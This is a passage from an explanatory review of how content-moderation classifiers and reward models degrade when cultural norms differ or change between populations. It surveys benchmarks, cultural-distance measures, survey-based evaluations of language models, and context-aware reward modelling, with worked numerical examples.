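| Moving home, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
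| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older (artificial) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The researchers chose these seven pairs to cover a range of shifts, so the table doesn't show how common each kind is. In the introduction, they report that conditional shift is the main cause in 80% of 169 pairs in which accuracy fell by more than eight points. Later, they report that it causes over half of the loss in 87.2% of those pairs, and over 60% of it in 70.2%.

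These figures are not quite consistent. The six natural settings have 50, 50, 3, 50, 13 and 3 possible targets, which makes 169 pairs. One of these pairs compares 2010 with 2017, and accuracy fell by only 6.4 points in that case, so 169 appears to be the number of pairs examined, not the number with large falls. Also, neither 87.2% nor 70.2% corresponds to a whole number of pairs out of 169, though both would fit a total of 47 (41 and 33 pairs), 94 or 141. The 80% may be rounded or based on a different cut-off. The safest reading is that conditional shift caused most of the loss in at least four fifths of the pairs with large falls, and that there were fewer than 169 such pairs.

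The pairs are not independent evidence either. Three settings account for 150 of the 169 pairs, and in each, one source state is compared with 50 targets, so an unusual source state would affect all 50 results.

The latest version of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), revised in August 2025, extends the benchmark to eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods. Conditional shift is still the most common kind, though the abstract no longer gives a percentage. Methods that train for the worst case within a limit did no better than ordinary ones, and model class mattered more than the size of the limit.

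Earlier research, mostly on images, had found that models' target accuracy rises almost linearly with their source accuracy. In WhyShift this relationship is strong for the two pairs in which changed inputs cause most of the loss, and weak for the others. A change in norms can weaken it by changing which model is more accurate. On the platform, flagging both insults and jokes is more accurate than flagging only insults under the source norm, but less accurate after the judgement of jokes changes. A developer who picks the moderation model that does best on source labels may therefore pick the worst one for the new users. In the move from California to Puerto Rico, using target labels instead of source labels to choose configurations substantially improved several kinds of model.

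### Locating the inputs that people judge differently

A developer who knows which inputs the populations judge differently can collect labels where they are most useful. Liu and colleagues find these inputs in four steps:

1. Train a domain classifier and calculate the weights for the shared distribution, as in DISDE.
2. With these weights, train one model on source labels and another on target labels.
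3. Calculate how far the two models' predictions differ for each input.
4. Fit a small decision tree to the differences. Each branch of the tree is a simple description of a group of inputs, and the developer picks out the groups with large differences.

On the platform, the two models would differ by 0.5 on jokes and not at all on other posts, so the tree would need only one split. In the income data, with 20,000 labels from California and 4,000 from Puerto Rico, one group where the models differed consisted of college-educated women over 30 who worked roughly full time in fields such as management, finance, law and education. Adding 250 Puerto Rican examples from this group improved accuracy there more than adding 250 random ones. The group also suggested that English proficiency was a missing input.

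Liu and colleagues present this as an illustration rather than a rigorous test. The method needs enough target labels to train a second model, which is more than an accuracy test or DISDE requires. With few labels, the tree may pick out groups where the second model is simply inaccurate. Sorting posts by topic, as in the Multi3Hate study, is a cruder alternative that needs fewer labels.

### Whether conditional shift is rarer in language

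WhyShift contains only tabular data, and Liu and colleagues conjecture that strong conditional shifts are less likely in images and language. A census record omits much of what determines a person's income, and the missing factors vary from place to place. They argue that a text usually contains most of what someone needs to label it, so the label should not change much unless the labelling is very noisy.

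That is plausible for many tasks, such as deciding whether a review mentions a refund, but it doesn't hold for judgements that depend on norms. The text of a post doesn't show who is reading it. The reader's background is therefore a missing factor like those the researchers blame for conditional shift in tabular data, and it too varies from place to place.

Multi3Hate allows a rough test. GPT-4o's labels for its English memes matched the American panel's labels 12.7 percentage points more often than the Indian panel's. Both panels labeled the same memes, so DISDE's two input terms would be zero and the whole gap would count as conditional shift. The gap is larger than the fall between California and Puerto Rico. Some of it may be noise from small panels, but noise alone would not explain why the Indian panel was mostly stricter.

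However, one comparison on memes chosen for being contested can't settle the conjecture, which is about how often such shifts occur. In CREHate, the average pair of countries disagreed only slightly more than chance would explain, though a few pairs disagreed much more. Strong conditional shift in language seems to be concentrated in particular topics and pairs of countries, so an average over all text could be low even if the shift is strong in some of them.

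### Estimating joint shifts without labels

DISDE handles simultaneous changes in inputs and judgements, but it needs target labels. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, try to do without them by introducing an assumption called sparse joint shift. Under this assumption, the label and a few features may change together in any way, but the distribution of the remaining features, given the label and those few features, must stay the same.

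One example is a model that predicts which customers will leave a company. Two years later, more customers leave in some states and fewer in others. The relationship between state and label has changed, so this is neither label shift nor covariate shift. But customers who leave in a given state still resemble those who left there before in age, spending and other features. If leavers and stayers differ enough in these features, one can work out how many will leave from the new mix of customers in each state. Label shift is the special case of sparse joint shift in which no features change. Sparse joint shift also covers covariate shift when only a few features are responsible.

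The SEES method searches for weights that depend on the label and at most m features and make the source inputs match the target inputs. It then estimates the target error from the weighted source labels and reports the selected features as an explanation. On datasets with natural shifts, it reduced the error in estimated performance by up to 66% compared with standard methods.

The solution is unique only if the unchanged features carry enough information about the label, which in general requires that no more than half of the features change. The platform has only one feature, the kind of post, so the method can't be used there when that feature changes. With more features, the method could detect a rise in hostile posts about one religion if their wording were distinctive and stayed the same.

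This method also cannot detect a pure change of norm, in which users judge the same posts differently. Chen and colleagues point out that when the inputs are identical, any estimate based on them should report no change in performance. Their definition leads to the same result, because a shift is identifiable only if no other distribution both fits the target inputs and satisfies the assumption. If the inputs haven't changed, the source distribution does both, so any sparse joint shift that has occurred is not identifiable. A developer who relies on the assumption has therefore already ruled out a pure change of norm.

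## Measuring cultural distance and change in norms

A developer with no labels from a new country may still have survey data about it. International surveys use the same questions in dozens of countries, so the developer can use the difference between two countries' answers as a proxy for the unknown difference between their norms. But the questions are about religion, family or government, and hardly ever about the posts a model has to classify. The proxy is useful only if people in countries with different survey answers also judge those posts differently.

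### The Kogut-Singh index

The most widely used measure of cultural distance comes from business research. Kogut and Singh (1988), in *The Effect of National Culture on the Choice of Entry Mode*, studied how companies enter foreign markets, for example by buying a local firm or starting a joint venture. They needed a number for how much two countries differ, and built one from scores that the psychologist Geert Hofstede had published in 1980. Hofstede scored countries on individualism, masculinity, acceptance of unequal power and avoidance of uncertainty. For countries i and j, the index is

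¼ × sum over k of (I_ki − I_kj)² / V_k

I_ki is country i's score on dimension k, and V_k is the variance of that dimension's scores across countries. Dividing by the variance puts the four dimensions on a common scale.

Peru, Turkey and France have similar scores on every dimension except individualism, where the variance is about 577. Treating the other differences as zero gives these distances:

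| Pair | Difference in individualism | Kogut-Singh index | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru and Turkey | 21 | 0.19 | 0.87 |
| Turkey and France | 34 | 0.50 | 1.42 |
| Peru and France | 55 | 1.31 | 2.29 |

On individualism, France is 2.6 times as far from Peru as Turkey is, but the index makes it 6.9 times as far because it squares the differences and, unlike the Euclidean formula, doesn't then take a square root. The index distances from Peru to Turkey and from Turkey to France therefore add up to only 0.69, while the distance from Peru to France is 1.31. Disagreement about posts between the first and last countries can't exceed the sum of the other two disagreements. If Peruvian and Turkish majorities disagree on 10% of posts, and Turkish and French majorities on 15%, then Peruvian and French majorities disagree on at most 25%, so no fixed multiple of the index could match the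 disagreement for all three pairs.

The choice of cultural data affects measured distance more than the choice of formula does. Beugelsdijk, Ambos and Nell (2018), in *Conceptualizing and measuring distance in international business research*, calculated distances for all available pairs of countries. Changing the formula made some difference, but replacing Hofstede's dimensions with another set had a major effect. They recommend a composite index only for arguments about distance in general, and a single dimension for anything more specific. Arguments about moderation are usually of the specific kind. In the Multi3Hate study of memes, agreement between countries depended heavily on the subject, which an index with one value per pair of countries cannot show.

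A cultural distance index doesn't show which of two countries is stricter. *Is Distance the Same Across Cultures?* uses Hofstede's data for 69 countries to show that the correlation between distance and the other country's culture varies greatly with the starting country. If the starting country is highly individualist, like the United States, a greater distance in individualism means the other country is less individualist, but if it is in the middle of the scale, the other country could be more or less individualist.

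### Distances between sets of answers

The Kogut-Singh index compares national scores, which hide how divided each country is. The Jensen-Shannon distance compares the full distribution of answers. Let p and q be the shares of two populations that choose each answer, and let m be the average of p and q. Then

d_JS = √(½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)), where KL(p‖m) = sum of p log₂(p/m)

On the platform with three kinds of post, 70% of source judges and 20% of target judges call a joke hateful, so their average, m, is 45%. The two divergences from m are 0.184 and 0.198, which average 0.191, so the distance is √0.191 = 0.44.

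The error bound based on disagreement uses the plain difference, 0.5. The plain difference and the Jensen-Shannon distance diverge most for rare answers. A rise in an answer's share from 50% to 60% adds 0.10 to the disagreement, as does a rise from 0% to 10%, but the Jensen-Shannon distance is 0.09 for the first and 0.23 for the second.

The Jensen-Shannon distance also ignores the order of the answer options. If everyone in one country strongly agrees with a statement, the distance to a country where everyone merely agrees is 1, the same as to a country where everyone strongly disagrees. The Wasserstein distance takes order into account. For evenly spaced options, it adds up the absolute gaps between the two countries' cumulative distributions and divides by the number of options minus one.

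*ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) uses this distance to measure how much a country has changed. In Bangladesh, for example, the share of people who considered army rule "very bad" fell from 70% in 1996 to 39% in 2018. The cumulative gaps are 0.121, 0.322 and 0.313, which average to a distance of 0.25. "Very bad" was still the most common answer in 2018, so comparing only the most common answers would have missed the change.

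For a question with two answers, the Wasserstein distance is simply |f_S(x) − f_T(x)|, the difference that appears in the error bound.

### Placing a model and a country on the same map

Most comparisons of models with countries use the World Values Survey, which has run in seven waves since 1981, the latest from 2017 to 2022. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) uses a dataset that combines it with a similar European survey and covers nationally representative samples of adults in 92 countries. According to *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), other kinds of data lack the surveys' combination of wide coverage, standard questions and details about each respondent.

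Researchers often plot the answers on two dimensions, which form the Inglehart-Welzel map. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with economic and physical security to self-expression. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) cites the political scientist Ronald Inglehart's finding that the two dimensions explain 71% of the variation between societies.

Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, placed four models on this map in four steps:

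1. Ask the model what share of a country's people would choose each answer to ten survey questions, and average ten attempts.
2. Turn each distribution into an average answer.
3. Standardise the averages with the survey's own means and standard deviations, and combine them into two coordinates.
4. Measure the distance to the country's coordinates in its latest survey.

The models were Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus. Across 40 countries, their average error ranged from 0.15 for Gemini to 0.24 for Qwen. The average country is 0.40 from the centre of the map, so the models placed countries fairly well. By country, the error ranged from 0.09 for Iran to 0.40 for Thailand.

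This tests what a model can predict about a country named in the prompt, but not which norm the model applies when no country is named. Without a named country, the models' answers were 0.49 to 0.62 away from the average country's position.

### Everyday norms are harder to predict than broad values

Broad values also don't directly show how people judge a particular act. The Global Study of Everyday Norms measures this more directly. More than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 behaviours, such as flirting or reading a newspaper, are in each of ten situations. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on predicting each society's average rating for each of the 150 combinations of behaviour and situation.

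All four models made societies look too similar. The spread of their predictions across societies was 43% to 49% of the real spread. They were also poor at predicting which societies were stricter. For the average scenario, predicted and real ratings had a correlation of 0.23 to 0.33. The models did best on kissing and flirting, and worst on ordinary behaviour such as talking. Prompts in the local language helped a little, but no model reproduced the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia in either English or Arabic.

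On the Inglehart-Welzel map, by contrast, the models mostly kept countries as far apart as they really are. Daryani and colleagues found significant compression of these distances in only three of eight combinations of model and dimension. The two studies used different models, but their results more likely differ because a map coordinate averages several questions, so errors on single questions can cancel out. This averaging doesn't help a moderation model, which has to judge single posts.

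When Eriksson and colleagues did not name a society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own predictions for the United States. For the fourth model, the United States was the second-closest match. These ratings were not especially close to Americans' actual ratings. A model can therefore default to its own idea of American norms, which may differ from the norms Americans hold.

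### Measurement invariance

Two countries can answer a survey question differently for reasons other than their values. *Online and Survey Representations of Well-Being* (2026) lists translation, different interpretations of a question and national habits of responding among the possible causes. Some populations, for instance, tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out.

A question has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way in every group. Researchers check this for a set of questions that are all meant to measure one value. They assume that a person in country c answers question j according to

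answer = τ_jc + λ_jc × value + noise

where λ is how strongly the answer depends on the value, and τ is the expected answer of someone whose value is zero. They then fit the model to all countries and add restrictions one at a time:

1. The same questions must depend on the same value everywhere (configural invariance).
2. λ must be equal across countries (metric invariance). Researchers can then compare how the value relates to other things, such as age.
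3. τ must be equal as well (scalar invariance). Only then can they compare national averages.

If a restriction makes the model fit the data noticeably worse, researchers reject that level of invariance. Suppose two countries have the same respect for authority, but a milder translation of one question raises answers in the second country by half a point. The loading λ is the same in both countries but the intercept τ is not, so the third restriction, which requires equal intercepts, fails.

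The check can't detect a habit of agreeing that raises the answers to every question in step with its λ, because the result looks exactly like a stronger value. Questions worded in opposite directions help, because people with a real opinion agree with one and disagree with the other. *GYROval* (2026) reports a test by Meyer and colleagues that used such questions on 56 language models. Scores on the two kinds of question correlated negatively in people (−0.69 to −0.82) but positively in the models (0.61 to 0.81), so models that agreed with a statement tended to agree with its opposite too. Response bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variance in the models' answers and 9% to 16% in people's. If all the questions point the same way, comparing a model's own answers with a country's can therefore make a habit of agreeing look like a shared value.

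Researchers have repeatedly rejected scalar invariance for the World Values Survey's measures of social liberalism and of support for democracy, according to *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (2026), which recommends treating countries' social liberalism scores as a ranking. Christian Welzel, who created one of the rejected indices, considers strict invariance unnecessary. According to *GYROval*, however, Sokolov found that only the index's questions on personal choice were comparable between countries. The dispute matters here because an error bound requires the size of the difference between countries, which a ranking doesn't provide.

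### Who the national average describes

Even a perfectly comparable national average may describe the wrong people. The survey's weights make its sample resemble a country's adults, but the target population is the product's users there, who may be mostly young people in cities. The national average also combines different groups and may not match any of them.

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) uses the European Social Survey, which records the backgrounds of 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel. With data like these, a developer who knows the ages and education of a product's users can reweight each country's survey answers to match them. This corrects for age and education, but not for differences between users and non-users of the same age and education.

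### How much populations change, and how much of it models predict

Norms also change between the survey and the model's launch. ChronoCulture measures how well models follow such changes. It contains 10,360 pairs of results from the World Values Survey and the International Social Survey Programme, each for the same question in the same country in two different years. The pairs cover 408 questions and 72 countries from 1985 to 2022. In about three quarters of them, the Wasserstein distance between the two results is larger than 0.03, which is roughly the distance sampling error alone would produce.

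Saha and colleagues gave six models the country, year and question, and asked them to predict the percentage of people who chose each answer. The models included GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. To separate errors about a country from errors about how it had changed, they kept the three quarters of questions on which each model's prediction without a year came closest to the real answers from some survey year. They counted a prediction as accurate if its distance from the real answers was at most 0.10.

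| Real change | Pairs before filtering | Accurate for both years | Predicted change as a share of real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.03 | 2,607 | 54–80% | – |
| 0.03 to 0.10 | 5,535 | 44–66% | 60–95% |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 1,828 | 23–37% | 38–50% |
| 0.20 or more | 390 | 10–20% | 26–40% |

(The ranges run from the lowest to the highest model. The last column gives medians and leaves out pairs for which a model predicted the same answers in both years.)

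The models usually predicted the direction of large changes correctly but predicted less than half their size. They also predicted a noticeable change in 30% to 36% of the pairs where people's answers had stayed the same. When little had changed, a single prediction that named no year was more accurate for both years than predictions that named each year. Large changes were hardest to predict on democracy, where the models were accurate for both years in 17% of pairs on average, compared with 40% for family. In the World Values Survey data, they were accurate for both years in 35% of pairs with large changes in Western countries and 16% in the Middle East and North Africa, although they were equally accurate in both regions when attitudes were stable.

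Daryani and colleagues found much the same on the Inglehart-Welzel map with newer models. They followed the 40 countries through three or four survey waves each, from about 1999 to 2023. Ten countries had moved steadily in one direction. For these, the models' median movement ranged from 45% of the real movement (Claude) to 68% (Qwen). But across all 36 countries that had moved, the shortfall was statistically significant only for Claude and GPT.

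Six countries, including India, Japan and Indonesia, had reversed direction, so the four models had 24 chances in total to reproduce a reversal. They turned sharply at the right time in seven cases, and in only four of those seven did they also cover at least half the real distance. Most societies drifted towards secular and self-expression values in this period, so a model can get the general direction right without capturing anything about a particular country's history.

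Daryani and colleagues also report that the models' undated picture of a country lags 4.5 to 7 years behind its latest survey. They measured the lag by finding the survey wave closest to the model's answer. This method can produce a lag but never a lead, so any error in placing the country adds to the lag. Picking a wave at random would give an average lag of about 1.2 waves, and the models' lags ranged from 0.67 waves (Gemini) to 0.97 (Claude). The evidence for an outdated picture is therefore weaker than it seems from the lags in years. ChronoCulture compares one model, Llama-3.3-70B, with random choice, and finds that its undated predictions matched the newest survey only slightly more often than chance.

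### Measured values depend on the task

Comparing a model with a country also assumes that the model has one set of values. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues tested this assumption in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), using five models ranging from Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6. They asked each model to choose between pairs of countries on questions such as which has the more interesting culture. The models made these choices either in answer to a direct question or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. This experiment and a second one, on trade-offs between outcomes, produced over 1.2 million choices.

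Changing the task significantly altered the choices in 37% of 300 comparisons. For Llama-3.3-70B, the figure was also 37%, compared with 10% for rewording the question and 5% for changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Compared with their average, all five models leaned more towards richer countries when asked the bare question and more towards poorer countries when writing a video script.

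In the second experiment, the broad ranking of 50 outcomes was nearly the same for every task, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but the finer trade-offs were unstable. For the median pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would exchange one for the other was 2.5 times as high in one task as in another.

An alignment score from a survey-style prompt therefore describes how the model answers surveys, and it may not hold when the same model drafts a news article for a user in the same country. Trhlik and colleagues did not use the World Values Survey, so the size of the effect on such scores is unknown. A developer could measure it by repeating the survey questions within users' real tasks and reporting the range of scores instead of a single one. Some findings are more robust. When Eriksson and colleagues changed both the question and the answer scale, every model still made societies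 look too similar.

### NormAd: judging by a stated norm

*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can apply a norm it knows. It uses about 2,600 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries, generated from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource. In one story, a guest passes a plate with her right hand. The model has to decide whether this was acceptable, unacceptable or neither. The prompt contains either the specific rule ("use your right hand"), a general value with the country's name, or the country's name alone.

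Two people given the rule matched the official labels 96% of the time. Small groups from India, China and South Korea, given the value and their own country, matched them 92% of the time. In *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026) ran newer models on a corrected version of the stories.

| | Rule | Value and country | Country only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, original stories | 88% | 62% | 51% |
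| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 63% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% | 72% | 65% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, acceptable or unacceptable only | 98% | 86% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, acceptable or unacceptable only | 98% | 97% | 94% |

(The last two rows average the accuracy on acceptable and unacceptable actions, calculated from Singh and colleagues' results.)

The low scores in the first three rows don't necessarily show a lack of progress since GPT-4, because they come largely from the "neither" label, which applies when a story's rule has nothing to do with the action. When the prompt names only a country, it leaves out the rule, so the model has no way to tell that the rule is irrelevant. Stories with this label make up 30% of the total, and Gemini got none of them right in the country-only condition. A model that missed all of them but judged every other story correctly would score 70%. Singh and colleagues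 therefore recommend scoring separately whether a model recognises that a norm applies and whether it judges the action correctly.

On the stories where the rule applies, both models judge almost perfectly when given the rule. When given only the country's name, GPT-5.6 Luna is wrong about a fifth of the time, so the remaining difficulty is mostly in knowing the norm. But rules of etiquette are easy to state, and NormAd gives each story one correct answer per rule. It doesn't test whether a model can predict that 70% of one population and 20% of another will object to a joke. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the Cultural Atlas records only the dominant norm in each country.

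### From a distance to the disagreement term

The disagreement term in the error bound equals the average Wasserstein distance between the two populations' labels for each post the model will judge. A developer can measure it by having people from both populations label those posts. Each post needs many judges, because chance differences between small panels inflate the average.

If only the overall shares of hateful labels are known, the difference between them is a lower limit on disagreement. In Multi3Hate, the Indian panel's share was nine points higher than the American panel's, so if the panels reflect their countries, the disagreement on those memes is at least 0.09. It could be much larger, because posts on which one country is stricter can offset posts on which the other is. On the platform, if judges become 25 points stricter about jokes and 25 points more lenient about insults,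 the overall share of hateful labels stays at 35%, but the disagreement is 0.10. Overall shares therefore don't provide the upper limit on disagreement needed for an error bound.

Distances based on other questions provide neither limit. Two countries could give identical answers about religion and government but opposite answers about sarcastic jokes. A developer could try to learn how distance relates to agreement from pairs of countries with both survey data and labels. CREHate's ten pairs are too few for this, and the correlation between distance and agreement in them was mainly due to Singapore.

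Using a language model to stand in for the target judges is riskier still. If it shrinks differences between societies by half, as in the study of everyday norms, the estimated disagreement will usually be too small and the bound will look safer than it is. Doubling every predicted difference wouldn't fix this, because the models often fail to predict which society is stricter.

Survey distances are more useful for deciding where to collect labels. If a company is entering five countries and can afford labels in two, it could reasonably start with the two that differ most from the source population. Answers to single questions can also help it choose which topics to label first. For instance, a large gap on whether homosexuality is justifiable is a reason to have local people start with posts about LGBTQ+ subjects.

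## Giving the model the user's cultural context

A classifier whose only input is the post has to give everyone the same answer. Even a developer who has measured the new users' norm can only replace one population's standard with another's. The alternative is to add the user's group, c, to the input. By the formula for a mixed population, if each group's norm P(Y|X,c) is the same in source and target, P(Y|X) can change only because the mix of groups has changed. With the pair (X,c) as the input, the joint distributions are

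source: P_S(X,c) × P(Y|X,c)

target: P_T(X,c) × P(Y|X,c)

Only the first factor differs, so the conditional shift has become a covariate shift. A model that can treat every combination of post and group separately needs no correction, and a less flexible one can be trained with importance weights.

On the platform with three kinds of post, the stricter group's share of the judges fell from six sevenths to one seventh. This group calls jokes hateful with probability 0.8, compared with 0.1 for the lenient group.

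| What the classifier flags | Error with the source mix | Error with the target mix |
|---|---|---|
| Insults and jokes, for everyone | 11% | 21% |
| Only insults, for everyone | 19% | 9% |
| Insults for everyone, jokes only for the stricter group | 8.7% | 7.3% |

The last rule is the best of the three in both populations, and a developer can learn it from source labels alone. It improves on the original classifier even in the source population, because it no longer applies the majority's standard to the minority. But it requires the platform to hide a post from some readers and show it to others. A platform that removes posts for everyone still has to choose between the groups.

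### English proficiency in WhyShift

In the WhyShift study of census data, Liu and colleagues suspected that English proficiency was a missing input in the income data, so they added it from the census survey. The Californian model's accuracy in Puerto Rico rose from 71.4% to 79.7%, which cut the drop in accuracy between the two places from 10.3 points to 2.1.

Accuracy in California rose by only 0.1 points, to 81.8%. A developer who tested the model only on source data would have seen no reason to collect the new feature.

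The same feature made no significant difference in South Dakota, where the original drop was 9.9 points, about 65% of it from conditional shift. Presumably, few people's incomes there depend on how well they speak English, and the missing factor was something else, such as local wages. Context that makes P(Y|X,c) stable for one target population may not do so for another.

### What the added context has to provide

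A model can learn to use context only if that context varies in the training data. California has residents with every level of English, so the model could learn how proficiency relates to income. In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested context that did not vary within the training data. They trained models on one US state and tested them on another, using three census datasets and 7,650 pairs of states. Some models also received a description of the state's economy from Wikipedia, or background written by GPT-4. Without further training, these descriptions improved predictions of income but worsened predictions of who had moved house.

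The results were probably mixed because each model saw the same description with every training example, so it could not learn what a different description would imply. Labels from the target state were often more useful. In the public health insurance dataset, fine-tuning on 32 of them raised the F1 score, which balances false alarms against misses, by 5.4 points on the 500 pairs with the strongest conditional shift and by an average of 1.2 points across all 2,550 pairs.

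The context also has to capture how the annotators differ from the users. Suppose the platform records each judge's country instead of their group. If it recruited older, stricter annotators in a country where its users are young and lenient, the model could learn a norm of 0.7 for that country when the users' norm is 0.2, and adding the country to the input would not help.

Finally, the developer normally has to observe c for both annotators and users. *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues, 2022) proves that a method can sometimes find the best target predictor without observing the group, using unlabelled target inputs and source data that include certain variables related to the group. In the paper's setting, the hidden group affects all the observed data, so a change in the group's size also changes the inputs. If strict and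 lenient users post the same things, a change in their proportions would not show up in unlabelled posts.

### Reward models and a changed mix of users

Reward models usually learn from pooled comparisons that do not record who made them. The standard method uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each reply a score r and sets

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Only the difference between the scores matters. It equals the logarithm of the odds that a person prefers A.

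Suppose reply A is formal and reply B is casual. One group, the formalists, chooses A 90% of the time, and the other group, the casuals, chooses A 20% of the time. If 80% of annotators are formalists, the pooled preference for A is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76

and the reward model learns to score A higher than B by ln(0.76/0.24) = 1.15. If only 20% of users are formalists, their preference for A is

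0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34

The reward model still scores A 1.15 higher than B, because its input has not changed. A reward model that also receives the user's group would score A 2.2 higher for formalists and B 1.4 higher for casuals, whatever the mix of users.

| Reply that the assistant gives | Annotators who get the reply they prefer | Users who get the reply they prefer |
|---|---|---|
| A to everyone | 76% | 34% |
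| B to everyone | 24% | 66% |
| A to formalists, B to casuals | 88% | 82% |

In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell call this kind of missing information "hidden context". They prove that, with enough data on randomly chosen pairs, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks replies by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a reply beats the alternatives. This order can contradict a majority even without distribution shift. If 60% of annotators rank three replies A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, most prefer A to B. But A wins an average of 60% of its comparisons and B wins 70% (40% against A and 100% against C), so the reward model scores B above A.

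Comparisons also don't show how much a reply matters to someone. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants, most of whom have high incomes and would rather not read about grants for poorer students. The assistant learns not to mention the grants, which helps most users slightly and harms low-income users a great deal.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a distribution of scores for each reply, so that a wide spread signals disagreement to the developer. When they trained such a model on data that combined two labelling criteria, it detected the hidden context. But *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) notes that these models still average over annotators for each reply, so they cannot follow one annotator's consistent preferences. The models can show that people disagree about a reply, but not which people would like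 it.

### Country-specific reward models trained on human ratings

The most direct test of context in reward models uses PRISM, a public dataset in which people from many countries talk to language models about controversial subjects and score the replies. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) trained separate reward models for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. They started from two existing "global" reward models, OpenAssistant and the newer Tülu 3, and tested each country's model on ratings from people whose data they had not used in training.

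The paper's own method, SCPO, can discard comparisons in which the country's rater agrees with the global model. It also gives less weight to those in which the global model gives the rater's choice a very low probability. With the basic setting, a comparison has a weight of 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 if that probability is 0.4, and 0.1/0.9 = 0.11 if it is 0.1.

| Reward model | OpenAssistant | Tülu 3 | OpenAssistant, only where raters disagreed with the global model |
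|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 58.6% | 62.6% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned on all the country's ratings | 62.1% | 62.9% | 27% |
| Fine-tuned only on disagreements | 46.9% | 39.1% | 63% |
| Best version of SCPO | 63.4% | 63.0% | 29% |

(Figures are averages over the seven countries. Guessing would give 50% in the first two columns. The global model scores zero in the last column by definition.)

Ordinary fine-tuning accounted for most of the improvement with OpenAssistant, and Tülu 3 hardly improved. The last column shows why the gains were small. Fine-tuning OpenAssistant on a country's ratings corrected about 11 percentage points of the global model's errors but introduced about 8 points of new ones. Training only on disagreements did worse overall than guessing, because the model learned to reverse the global model's verdict even where the country agreed with it.

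It is also unclear how much of the gain is cultural, because the baselines do not include a model fine-tuned on another country's PRISM ratings. Some of the improvement may come from learning what PRISM's conversations and ratings are like in general. All the training data, including those from Chile and Mexico, are in English.

SCPO's weights raise a further problem when norms differ sharply. They reduce the influence of strong disagreements because these may be errors or extreme views, but a real reversal of the norm looks the same. In the example with formal and casual replies, the global model gives A a probability of 76%. Suppose the developer now collects comparisons from the new users, 66% of whom choose B, and applies the weights without discarding anything. Each choice of B counts for 0.24/0.76 = 0.32 and each choice of A counts in full, so the retrained model still favours A, with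 a probability of 62%. Using the weights alone worked best for Tülu 3. If the developer also discarded the agreements, only choices of B would remain, and the model would favour B more strongly than the users do.

### Training on survey answers

Ratings from each country are expensive, so developers have also tried training on the World Values Survey. In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a separate adapter (a small set of additional weights) for each of ten cultures. They tested every adapter on every culture's posts, using 68,607 texts that people had annotated for offensiveness.

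If a model learned local norms from survey answers, each culture's adapter should do best on that culture's posts, as the Korean adapter should on Korean posts. The researchers divided each local adapter's F1 score by the best score any adapter achieved on the same posts, then averaged the results across cultures. The average was 0.76 for Llama-3.1-8B, so another culture's adapter was often clearly better than the local one. They conclude that survey data alone can homogenise cultural norms.

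Some of the apparent benefit of survey training had little to do with values. Survey training raised the basic version of Llama's F1 score from 23.8 to 27.2, but it also cut its share of unusable answers from 20% to 15%. The version already trained to follow instructions gave half as many unusable answers after survey training, but its score fell from 30.0 to 28.0.

Adding NormAd's short stories about etiquette raised Llama's average from 0.76 to 0.89 and improved its detection of offensive posts. The stories show how a norm applies to a particular act, unlike a survey question about the importance of family. Qwen2.5-7B gained less, rising from 0.92 with survey data alone to 0.94 with the stories, and its detection of offensive posts did not improve. A high average rules out a better adapter from another culture, but it does not show that the model has learned ten different norms, because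 ten adapters that behaved identically would score a perfect 1.0.

### Naming a country in the prompt

A prompt is the easiest way to add context, since it requires no training. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave eight models a 24-question survey based on Hofstede's cultural dimensions. They asked each question 50 times without naming a country, and 50 times for each of six countries, telling the model to answer as someone from that country would. They then added up the differences between the models' scores and each country's real scores on six dimensions.

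| Country named | Change in distance from that country, summed over eight models |
|---|---|
| India | −22% |
| Japan | −19% |
| China | −17% |
| United States | −13% |
| Iran | +4% |
| France | +14% |

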